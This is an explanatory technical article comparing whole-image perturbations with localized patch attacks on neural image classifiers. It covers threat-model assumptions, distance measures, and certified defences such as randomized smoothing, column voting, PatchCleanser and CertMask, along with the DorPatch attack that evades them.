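# Small Changes to Every Pixel and Large Changes to One Region: Threat Models for Attacks on Image Classifiers

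## The two attackers: what each may change and what each must know

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns the name of a category, such as "panda" or "toaster". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) are learned from labelled photographs. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by altering the picture, and researchers have concentrated on two ways of doing this. One attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to see. The other changes only a small region, but by any amount, for instance by placing a printed sticker in front of the camera. Both attack a trained model while it is in use, and tampering with the training data is a separate subject.

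Each attack comes with several assumptions about what the attacker can access and what the attacker knows, and most of these can vary independently. The common descriptions of the two attacks as invisible and visible, or as digital and physical, are therefore not very accurate.

### From pixels to a label

A greyscale picture is a list of numbers, one per pixel, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers. Here x is the whole list and xᵢ is a single entry. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the network as a function F that takes x and returns one score for each category. A last step, the softmax, makes the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The label is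 the category with the highest score. If "panda" scores 0.6 and "gibbon" 0.1, the attacker must find a change to x that raises some other score above that of "panda".

The main tool for finding such a change is the gradient of the classifier's error on the correct label with respect to the pixels. It has one entry for each pixel value in x, giving the rate at which the error grows when that value rises slightly and all the others stay fixed. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel increases the error, and a negative entry means that darkening it does. The attacker uses the same calculus as training, but changes the picture instead of the weights. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, computes all 150,528 entries in one backward pass through the network.

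The simplest attack built on this is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

J is the error (the "cost" that training is meant to reduce), y is the correct label, ∇ₓJ is the gradient just described, and ε is the step size. The attack moves every pixel value by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the error.

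Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect of tiny changes using a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If an attacker changes each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score grows by ε times the number of values times the average size of a weight. With 150,528 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and a step of 1/255, the score moves by about 5.9, although the average pixel value contributes only 0.00004. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way. Other researchers have proposed different explanations, but the arithmetic gives a fair idea of how an invisible change can have a large effect.

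### What counts as an adversarial example, and where the two attacks came from

Definitions of "adversarial example" vary, and only the broad one covers both attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines it broadly, as an input designed specifically to force a machine learning system into an erroneous output. Many authors add that the input must resemble the original. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still includes this requirement, giving the example of two panda pictures that look identical to a person but receive different labels. Under the narrower definition, a photograph with a garish sticker in it is not an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner excluded hidden voice commands from the term for the same reason, since the altered audio does not resemble the original.

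The small-change attack is the older of the two. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the gradient-based version to 2013 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and credits Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues with developing it independently. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example" and showed the effect on deep image classifiers by searching for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label.

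Localized attacks followed three years later, in 2016, when Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face recognition systems misidentify the wearer (*Accessorize to a Crime*). A face recognizer of this type is a classifier whose categories are people. They had first computed subtle changes to the whole face, but judged this far from practical because nobody could reproduce so faint a pattern on a real face and a camera would probably fail to capture it. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues designed a printed sticker meant to work in any scene, not just on one person's face. Their standard example makes a classifier report a toaster.

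*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had already compared its attack with the eyeglass frames from Sharif's group. Its attacker could change every pixel slightly, while Sharif's could make large changes but only to the few pixels on the frames.

### Two sets of allowed pictures

Carlini and colleagues describe a threat model as a statement of an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The capabilities need a limit, because otherwise the attacker could swap the panda photograph for a photograph of a toaster, which the classifier would be correct to label "toaster". Researchers usually set this limit by defining, for each picture x, a set of altered pictures x′ that the attacker may submit. The attacker wins if the classifier mislabels any picture in the set.

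For the global perturbation the set consists of all pictures of the form

x′ = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

For the localized perturbation it consists of all pictures of the form

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, with m covering at most a given area.

The mask m is a list of zeros and ones, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The attacker's value from p replaces the original pixel where m is 1, and the original stays where m is 0. Both formulas also require the result to be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) gives the same two formulas but uses p for the mask and δ for the patch's content.

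The localized formula can also be written as x + δ, with δ = m ⊙ (p − x). This change is zero outside the mask and can be as large as the full pixel range inside it. Mathematically, the two attackers differ only in the constraints on δ.

The following budgets are typical. Digital pictures often store each value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not react to differences smaller than one step between levels, and their best-known example used an ε of that size. Kurakin and colleagues went up to 16 steps out of 255, on the view that people perceive such a change as slight noise, if at all. In localized attacks, the eyeglass frames covered about 6.5% of the face image, and Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, used a square of 84 × 84 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture, or 14% of its area.

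An area limit does not specify who decides where the mask goes, so two papers can study patches of equal area and still give the attacker quite different powers. Sharif's frames sit where glasses are normally worn. Brown's group placed their patch at random during training and testing so that the attacker would not depend on its position. Dutta and Zhang's attacker searches each picture for the best position, and a square of that size has 19,881 possible positions in such a picture.

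### Measuring the size of a change

Three measures of δ recur in the literature. L0 counts the pixels that changed. For colour pictures, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three values changed. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same. L2 is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, so the global attacker's rule |δᵢ| ≤ ε limits L-infinity.

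Take a greyscale picture of four pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), and three altered versions of it.

| Altered picture | Change δ | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7) | (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B: (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.0) | (0, 0, 0, −0.8) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C: (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8) | (+0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The L2 figure for A is √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.2. Of the three, a global attacker with ε = 0.1 may submit only A, while a localized attacker who may repaint one pixel may submit only B or C. L2 gives A and C the same size, so a limit on L2 does not separate the two attackers. In a full-sized picture, changing all 150,528 values by 1/255 gives an L2 of about 1.52, less than the 1.73 from turning a single black pixel white.

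L0 comes closer to describing a patch, but it ignores position. Fifty changed pixels have the same L0 whether they form a block or are scattered across the image, and only the block can fit on a sticker. The localized threat model therefore needs a mask as well as a count. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they declined to name a best one.

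### Four assumptions that often travel together

Beyond the allowed change, an attack rests on assumptions about the model, the picture, the point of access and the goal.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute the gradient directly. An attacker who receives only the scores can submit slightly different pictures and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. An attacker who sees only the winning label has much less information to guide the search, but *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a patch attack for this situation. An attacker who gets no answers at all must train or download a substitute model, attack that, and hope the result also works on the target model (a transfer attack).

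The labels for these levels vary. NIST uses "black-box" for everything from score access down to near-total ignorance, and "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing a network's structure but not its weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists "no-box" as a fourth category, for an attacker with neither knowledge nor direct access. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and describes white-box analysis as a way to test against the worst case. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not follow.

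Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know about the picture. The fast gradient sign method needs the exact picture, because the gradient depends on it. A universal perturbation can be made without knowing the picture it will be applied to. To make their universal patch, Brown and colleagues paste a candidate into many training pictures at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjust it by gradient steps to maximize the average log-probability of the target label. Since the average runs over many pictures, the patch cannot depend on the details of any one of them. Whole-image perturbations can also be universal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found faint ones that work on most pictures, as both NIST and Brown's group note. Sharif's attacker has partial knowledge, because she has photographs of her own face but cannot know the exact frame that the camera will capture.

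The point of access is where the attacker's hand enters the chain from world to label. Much of the literature assumes, often without saying so, that the attacker edits the digital file directly. Kurakin and colleagues wrote that all earlier work on adversarial examples had done so, and they printed their pictures and photographed them to see what would survive. Physical attackers can get at three other places:

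- the object, as with eyeglass frames on a face or stickers on a road sign;
- the scene around the object, as with a patch lying on the table beside a banana, or light from a projector;
- the camera, as with a translucent sticker on the lens.

Two surveys, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), both divide sticker attacks into those on the lens and those on the object. The formulas above fit the lens case slightly less well. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a small opaque dot on the lens appears in the picture as a see-through blot that blends the dot's colour with whatever lies behind it, so the mask takes values between 0 and 1.

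Finally, attacks differ in their goals. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack may produce any wrong label. Sharif and colleagues call these impersonation and dodging. Untargeted success is easier and can be trivial. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose standard test has 1,000 categories, the classifier may only have to mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin's group therefore also aimed for the label the classifier considered least likely. Some targets are harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest and the hardest.

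The table lists what the standard version of each attack assumes. The standard versions are the fast gradient sign method, which makes small changes to every pixel, and the frames and the printed patch, which make large changes to one region.

| Assumption | Small change to every pixel | Eyeglass frames | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Weights | Weights | Weights of one or more models |
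| Knowledge of the picture | The exact picture | Photographs of the wearer | None |
| Point of access | Digital file | Object (the wearer's face) | Scene |
| Goal | Usually untargeted | Either | Targeted |

Summaries of the field tend to blur the top row. Brown and colleagues write that their attacker needs no prior knowledge of the lighting, the camera angle, the other items in the scene or the type of classifier. Averaging over pictures and placements removes much of the need to know the scene and the viewpoint, but not the classifier. To fool an unknown classifier, the attacker has to rely on a patch trained on known models, which is a transfer attack, and in their own trials this needed a larger patch. Sharma and colleagues describe patch attacks in general as universal and as workable without any knowledge of the system, as if the two properties always went together. They also define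 a "digital attack" as one that needs access to every pixel, which confuses how much of the image changes with where the attacker intervenes. A coloured film between lens and object, one of the attacks in the 2022 survey, can tint the whole picture without anyone touching a file. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition systems, handles this better by treating the type of perturbation, the attacker's knowledge of the system, the goal, and whether the attack is individual or universal as separate dimensions, and varying each.

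### Visibility is a separate property

Chen and colleagues call whole-image attacks "imperceptible" and patch attacks "perceptible". These common labels describe the typical cases, but they don't follow from the two formulas, since the localized attacker may repaint the region in any colours, including colours close to the original ones.

Dutta and Zhang built a patch that is hard to see. Their method finds a region that influences the classifier and has enough texture to hide changes, then penalizes changes where the eye is sensitive and keeps each pixel's base colour. In a test with 28 viewers, people correctly picked out the altered picture 4.2% of the time. But the attacker must have the classifier's weights, know the exact picture and make a new patch for each one. An attacker who changes every pixel can make the change plainly visible just by raising ε. Kurakin and colleagues raised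 it as far as 128 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, where the fast gradient sign method distorted the pictures so much that people could not recognize them either.

A change can also be easy to see without raising suspicion. Sharif and colleagues required only that their attack be inconspicuous, meaning that a bystander either does not perceive it or takes it for something natural. They used glasses, which are natural on a face. Brown's group disguised one of their patches as a tie-dye peace sign. Like the global attacker, they used a penalty on distance, but they measured the patch's distance from the tie-dye pattern rather than from the scene it would cover.

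## What can be proved about small changes everywhere and large changes in one place

A threat model fixes the set of pictures an attacker may submit, so researchers can reason about the whole set at once, including attacks that nobody has tried. They can estimate how much damage an attacker can do, or prove that no perturbation within the threat model can change the label of a particular picture. Such a proof is called a certificate.

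### Many small changes against a few large ones

In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, a change δ shifts the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of pixel value i. If every |δᵢ| is at most ε, this sum can reach εsn, where n is the number of pixel values and s is the average absolute weight. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If all weights have the same size, noise that moves each value up or down by ε at random typically shifts the score by about εs√n. In a 224 × 224 colour picture, where n is 150,528, the deliberate change then shifts the score about 388 times as far. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an ε of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

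Their paper does not consider patches, and the extension here is a new calculation, not a published result. Suppose a patch covers a share f of the picture, or fn pixel values, and each value can move across the full range from 0 to 1. If the weights under the patch have the same average size as the rest, the patch moves the score by up to fmn. This equals εmn when f = ε, regardless of the number of pixels or the average size of the weights. For ε = 4/255, the patch would cover 1.57% of 50,176 pixels, or about 787 pixels, a square of roughly 28 × 28.

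Assuming that each pixel in the patch can change by the full range overestimates the patch's effect. A pixel of brightness v can rise by at most 1 − v or fall by at most v, and the sign of its weight determines which change helps the attacker. If positive and negative weights are equally common and unrelated to brightness, the average useful change is one half, so the patch needs twice the area, about 40 × 40 pixels.

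| ε for the global attacker | Matching square, full range | Matching square, half range | L2 size, global change | L2 size, full-range patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 14 × 14 | 20 × 20 | 1.5 | 24.3 |
| 4/255 | 28 × 28 | 40 × 40 | 6.1 | 48.6 |
| 8/255 | 40 × 40 | 56 × 56 | 12.2 | 68.7 |
| 16/255 | 56 × 56 | 79 × 79 | 24.3 | 97.2 |

Researchers chose their budgets for quite different reasons, but the budgets are similar on this scale. The eyeglass frames of Sharif's group covered 6.5% of the face image, equivalent to an ε of about 17/255 at full range or 8/255 at half range. Kurakin's group used an ε of up to 16/255. The L2 columns differ much more. At ε = 4/255, the patch has eight times the L2 norm of the global change, although both move the linear score by the same amount. This difference matters for the certificates below.

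The calculation is simplified in several ways. Real weights are uneven, and a patch attacker can look for the place where they are largest. A 28 × 28 square has 38,809 possible positions in such a picture, and if the weights in the best position are on average three times as large as those in the whole picture, the patch needs only a third of the calculated area. A classifier also compares many scores, so the result depends on the gap between the correct label's score and a rival's. Most seriously, neural networks are not linear, so a gradient describes the score well only near the original picture, and the patch attacker moves pixel values as far from the original as they will go.

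The linear explanation has evidence against it even for small changes. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) studied piecewise-linear networks, which divide the space of possible pictures into regions and are exactly linear within each one. Their program finds every point at which a straight line between two pictures enters a new region. They ran it on the line from an original picture to its fast-gradient-sign version, using small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour photographs in ten categories). The line crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed in one if the network behaved linearly over that distance. In one set of normally trained networks, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction.

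Crossing regions matters because the gradient changes between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient at the original picture differed from the gradients along the way by more than 250% on average, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale for a real network. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions than ordinary ones, which means the more robust networks were more linear. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

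### A certificate from random noise

A certificate must hold for the actual network, including its nonlinearity. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids having to analyze that nonlinearity by assuming nothing about the network's inner workings. Its method, randomized smoothing, wraps any classifier in a procedure whose answers change slowly as the image changes.

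The procedure adds random noise to every pixel value of the picture x, drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ, and asks the original classifier for a label. It repeats this with fresh noise many times. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that comes up most often. Call the probability of that label p_A and the probability of the runner-up p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed answer stays the same for every change δ whose L2 size is below

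R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of the area under the curve lies to the left of that point. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the formula gives 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and shifting x by δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. All that is known about the original classifier is that it gives label A to at least a share p_A of the first cloud. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier, among all those consistent with this fact, would give label A to the smallest share of the shifted cloud. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For that worst case, the share of the shifted cloud with label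 A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ is the reverse conversion, from position to probability. Label A keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which is true whenever ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With two labels p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula for R reduces to the same expression.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. In the main experiments, it used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. The finite sample also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label.

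A radius of 1.16 is far too small to cover either attacker's changes. Changing every value by 4/255 has an L2 size of 6.1. The radius covers every permitted change only if ε is at most about 0.76/255, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image. It covers changes of 4/255 only if they affect no more than about 5,500 of the 150,528 values. Turning a single black pixel white already exceeds the radius, and the 28 × 28 patch has an L2 size of 48.6.

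More noise would enlarge the radius, but not by enough, because certifying 6.1 with p_A at 0.99 would require a σ of about 2.6, a standard deviation more than twice the distance from black to white. A better proof from the same information would not help either. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any change larger than R, some classifier has the same p_A and p_B, and the change overturns its smoothed answer. Certifying a larger radius requires other knowledge about the classifier. Smoothing cannot rule out a successful attack beyond the radius, but such an attack may still fail.

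Small pictures are easier to certify. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so changing each by 4/255 has an L2 size of only 0.87, and a radius of 1.0 covers every such change. Cohen and colleagues point out that large pictures partly make up for their size by staying recognizable under stronger noise, but their ImageNet results don't close the gap. They certified 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. A radius of 3.0 corresponds to an ε of about 2/255, and the classifier that reached it labelled only 44% of unaltered pictures correctly.

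### Why a patch is easier to contain

A patch can be very large in L2 and still leave most of the picture unchanged. Levine and Feizi (2020) used this fact to certify robustness to patches in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. Their base classifier receives only a narrow vertical column of the picture, with everything else blanked out. The column moves across the picture one pixel at a time and wraps around at the edge, so a picture 224 pixels wide yields 224 columns. The classifier labels each column separately, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

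A square patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of the picture. If each column is 19 pixels wide, it can touch the patch only if its left edge lies between 18 pixels to the left of the patch and the patch's rightmost pixels, which makes 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 positions. The attacker can change those 50 votes in any way but cannot change the other 174. At worst, all 50 move from the winner to the runner-up and the lead shrinks by 100, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe. If the correct label wins by 163 to 61, the worst outcome is 113 to 111.

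Unlike proofs based on smoothing with noise, this one has no chance of error, because the program checks every column instead of sampling. It holds no matter how much the pixel values change. It also doesn't depend on the height of the patch, so it would hold for a 32-pixel stripe from top to bottom.

The guarantee against patches depends on the altered pixels being next to each other. Levine and Feizi give the example of an 8 × 8 picture, a 3 × 3 patch and a classifier that sees only four pixels. The chance that the patch covers at least one of those four pixels is 46% if they are scattered at random and 25% if they form a 2 × 2 block. Earlier certificates covered any set of altered pixels up to a given number (an L0 limit), but they did poorly against patches because they didn't use the fact that a patch's pixels are adjacent.

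The method proves nothing against the global attacker, as Levine and Feizi state explicitly. Every column contains altered pixels, so the attacker can affect all 224 votes at once.

Using narrow columns lowers accuracy, because a column often doesn't show enough to identify the object. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tested the defense against 42 × 42 patches, using columns 25 pixels wide. The classifier was right on 44.6% of unaltered pictures, and they could certify 13.9% of the pictures.

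### PatchCleanser and the proof by double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a defence that works with any classifier. It hides one part of the picture at a time with a square mask and leaves the rest visible. The masks are positioned so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. Trying every mask position would take some 40,000 predictions per picture, so the masks are larger than the patch and placed further apart. For a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions in each direction, the paper's formula gives 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels, placed at intervals of about 33 pixels, each hiding 8% of the picture.

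The defence runs as follows.

1. It applies each mask in turn and records the classifier's label. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority, keeps that mask in place, and adds every mask of the set as a second one. If all these two-mask labels agree with the first mask's label, it returns that label.
3. If no such label passes the test, it returns the majority label from the first round.

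Xiang and colleagues certify a picture by applying every pair of masks to the clean version, including each mask paired with itself, and checking whether the classifier still gives the true label. If it does every time, no single patch of the stated size can make the defence return a wrong answer.

The proof rules out a wrong label at each of the three steps. In step 1, some mask covers the patch completely. The picture under that mask is identical to the clean picture under the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly and a wrong label can't be unanimous. In step 2, suppose a mask that missed the patch produced a wrong label. One of the second masks covers the patch and gives the correct label, so the two-mask labels disagree and the defence discards the wrong label. In step 3, the defence could return a wrong label only if that label were in the majority. The correct label would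 then be in the minority, and the mask that covers the patch would have passed the test in step 2, because every second mask on top of it gives the correct label. The defence would therefore have returned the correct label before reaching step 3.

The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence, but it assumes a single patch no larger than the defender's estimate. Certificates against global changes also hold only up to a stated size.

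With PatchCleanser, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet test pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels anywhere in the picture. The defended classifier correctly labelled 83.9% of unaltered pictures. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, still described PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for single-label classifiers.

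### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no attack allowed by the threat model can change the label. It is a lower bound on accuracy under those attacks, because they may also fail on pictures that nobody can certify.

For patches, the highest recent certified accuracy on ImageNet comes from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It uses one round of masks, placed so that each possible patch lies completely under at least k of them, with k = 6 in the main tests. The paper reports 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% patch and 96.4% on CIFAR-10 for a 2.4% patch, compared with 62.1% and 89.1% for PatchCleanser with the same type of network. CertMask also needs far fewer predictions, because their number grows with the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's grows with the square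 of that number.

However, the argument for the new figure is weaker than PatchCleanser's. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks are needed and where to place them, but not the voting rule, which returns a label that appears exactly k times when the labels disagree. An attacker who could control the label of each remaining masked picture separately might make a wrong label appear exactly k times too, and coverage alone doesn't rule this out.

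Traffic signs, a standard example in writing about patch attacks, are hard to certify. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 categories, with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. With normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the test pictures. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike. For one network, masks at the border caused error rates of about 3%, while each of the four central masks caused rates of 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified.

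Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs already covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. This raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for a small network and 60.0% for a larger one, but lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by 0.6 and 2.4 points respectively. The larger network correctly classified 85.7% of signs with actual digital patches, well above the certified minimum. However, those patches targeted the undefended network, and a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

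All of these figures describe clean test pictures with known labels. A system in use doesn't know the right label, and the pictures it receives may already carry a patch. It can instead check whether every masked version gets the same label as the unmasked picture. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proved that this check always fails on a successfully patched version of a certifiable picture, because the mask that covers the patch restores the original label, which differs from the patched picture's label. The paper's method uses up to four masks and tests separately for a clean picture and for one with a single patch. It certified 35.1% of attacked ImageNet pictures for a patch 16 pixels wide. The guarantee assumes that every incoming picture is either clean or has exactly one patch.

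Other certificates give weaker guarantees but cover larger patches or more images. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) proves that the correct label stays among the classifier's top k answers, and certified 29.9% to 57.3% of samples even with patches 96 pixels wide. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) certifies that an attack will trigger a warning, but does not recover the correct label. It could certify nearly all correctly classified ImageNet images against 32-pixel patches. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can trigger the warning in this type of defence at will, which leaves a driverless car, for example, with no label to act on.

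Recent certificates for changes to every pixel still mostly limit the L2 size of the change. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) compares its method with earlier ones on CIFAR-10. Among these, SmoothAdv, which combines smoothing with adversarial training, certifies 81.0% of pictures at a radius of 0.25, 54.4% at 0.5 and 34.8% at 1.0. The 2026 method certifies more pictures at all three radii. On ImageNet, it beats all methods except those that first clean the picture with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), and it runs 9 to 12 times faster than those.

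| What the attacker may change | Dataset | Limit | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | ImageNet | L2 of 0.5 | 49% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Every pixel | ImageNet | L2 of 3.0 | 12% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Every pixel | CIFAR-10 | L2 of 1.0 | 34.8% (SmoothAdv) | *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* |
| One square patch | ImageNet | 42 × 42 pixels | 13.9% | Levine and Feizi |
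| One square patch | ImageNet | 2% of pixels | 62.1% | Xiang and colleagues |
| One square patch | ImageNet | 2% of pixels | 75.5% | Lyu and colleagues |
| One square patch | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% of pixels | 96.4% | Lyu and colleagues |
| One square patch | GTSRB | 2.4% of pixels | 60.0% | Saxena and colleagues |
| One square patch, already in the picture | ImageNet | 16 × 16 pixels | 35.1% | Zhou and colleagues |

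The percentages for the two attackers are not directly comparable, but the linear calculation gives a rough way to compare the sizes of their changes. A patch that covers 2% of the picture and can change its pixels across their full range can move a linear score as far as a global change with an ε of about 5/255, which has an L2 norm of nearly 8. Certificates on ImageNet cover well over half the test pictures against the patch, but only 12% against global changes at an L2 radius of 3.0, the largest in the table. A defender facing a patch can always find a view of the picture that the attacker hasn't touched, which isn't possible when the attacker changes every pixel.

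### When the patch comes in pieces

That advantage disappears if the attacker spreads the altered pixels across the image. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a paper on defending against several patches at once, criticizes certificates such as column voting for relying on assumptions about patch size and placement that often fail in practice. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, NDSS 2024) presents an attack designed to break the assumption that the altered pixels lie in a single region.

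DorPatch changes a limited share of the pixels, in many small pieces scattered over the picture. Most pixels stay untouched and the altered ones don't form a region, so by the definitions used so far this is neither a patch nor a global perturbation. The attacker needs the classifier's weights but doesn't need to know which defence is in use. While optimizing the pieces, the method repeatedly hides random parts of the picture, so that the pieces still visible have to fool the classifier by themselves. PatchCleanser's masks then remove a few pieces but leave enough others to fool the classifier.

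On ImageNet, DorPatch reduced accuracy to 10.2% when it altered 3% of the pixels and PatchCleanser was set for patches of the same total area. A conventional square patch of equal area left accuracy at 89.1%. He and colleagues also counted how often the defence certified a wrong label, in which case a user would see a wrong answer marked as guaranteed. They treated a label as certified when all the two-mask predictions agreed. The square patch never caused a wrong certification, as expected from the argument of Zhou and colleagues. DorPatch caused one for 49.8% of the attacked pictures, and the figure ranged from 38.1% to 87.1% across all combinations of attack size and mask size.

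Scattering the pieces was not enough by itself. An older attack with several separate stickers left accuracy at 56.4% in the same setting and obtained a certificate for a wrong label in only 0.8% of cases. When He and colleagues removed the random hiding from their own method, accuracy under attack rose again to 86.7% and the false certificates disappeared.

PatchCleanser's theorem still holds, since it covers only a single patch that fits under one mask. But a real attacker can use several stickers, and the theorem doesn't guarantee protection against that. Column voting has the same weakness. With columns 19 pixels wide, a piece 7 pixels wide can touch 25 of the 224 votes, so nine such pieces, spaced evenly across the picture and covering less than 1% of its area in total, can touch them all.

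A defender can extend the proof to several patches by applying several masks at once, but the number of predictions needed rises steeply. With 36 mask positions, He and colleagues put the full two-round check at 630 predictions per picture for one patch, about 198,000 for two and 25.5 million for three. They tested a single round with two masks at a time, which takes less computation, and it raised accuracy against the 3% attack from 10.2% to 16.3%.

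The scattered patch also works in print, though only on a small scale so far. He and colleagues printed two pictures of street signs, glued the cut-out pieces of the patch onto them and filmed them from 0.4 and 0.7 metres, at angles of up to 30 degrees and in varying light. With 12% of the pixels altered, the classifier protected by PatchCleanser classified at most 2.4% of the frames correctly. Preparing the pieces took about half an hour, compared with five minutes for a single-piece patch. The attack is much less effective without access to the weights. When they built it on one network and used it against another, with 6% of the pixels altered and no defence in place, it succeeded 45.3% of the time.

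## Digital experiments by attackers who know the whole model

A certificate sets a lower limit on how often a classifier stays correct under attack. Attack experiments, such as the DorPatch tests, set only an upper limit, because a better attack may succeed on pictures that the tested one failed to change. The most demanding experiments give the attacker the model's weights, exact gradients and the ability to edit the digital file. Researchers report the results as robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, or as a success rate, the share of pictures on which the attack reaches its goal.

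These experiments measure the worst case that known attack methods can find within a threat model. They cannot show whether anyone could carry out the attack, because they assume the attacker already has the weights and a way to submit the altered file. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested eyeglass frames and stickers by pasting them into digital pictures. They ignored printing and changes of viewpoint, and they acknowledge that this makes their attacker somewhat stronger than one who must alter a real object.

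### From one gradient step to many

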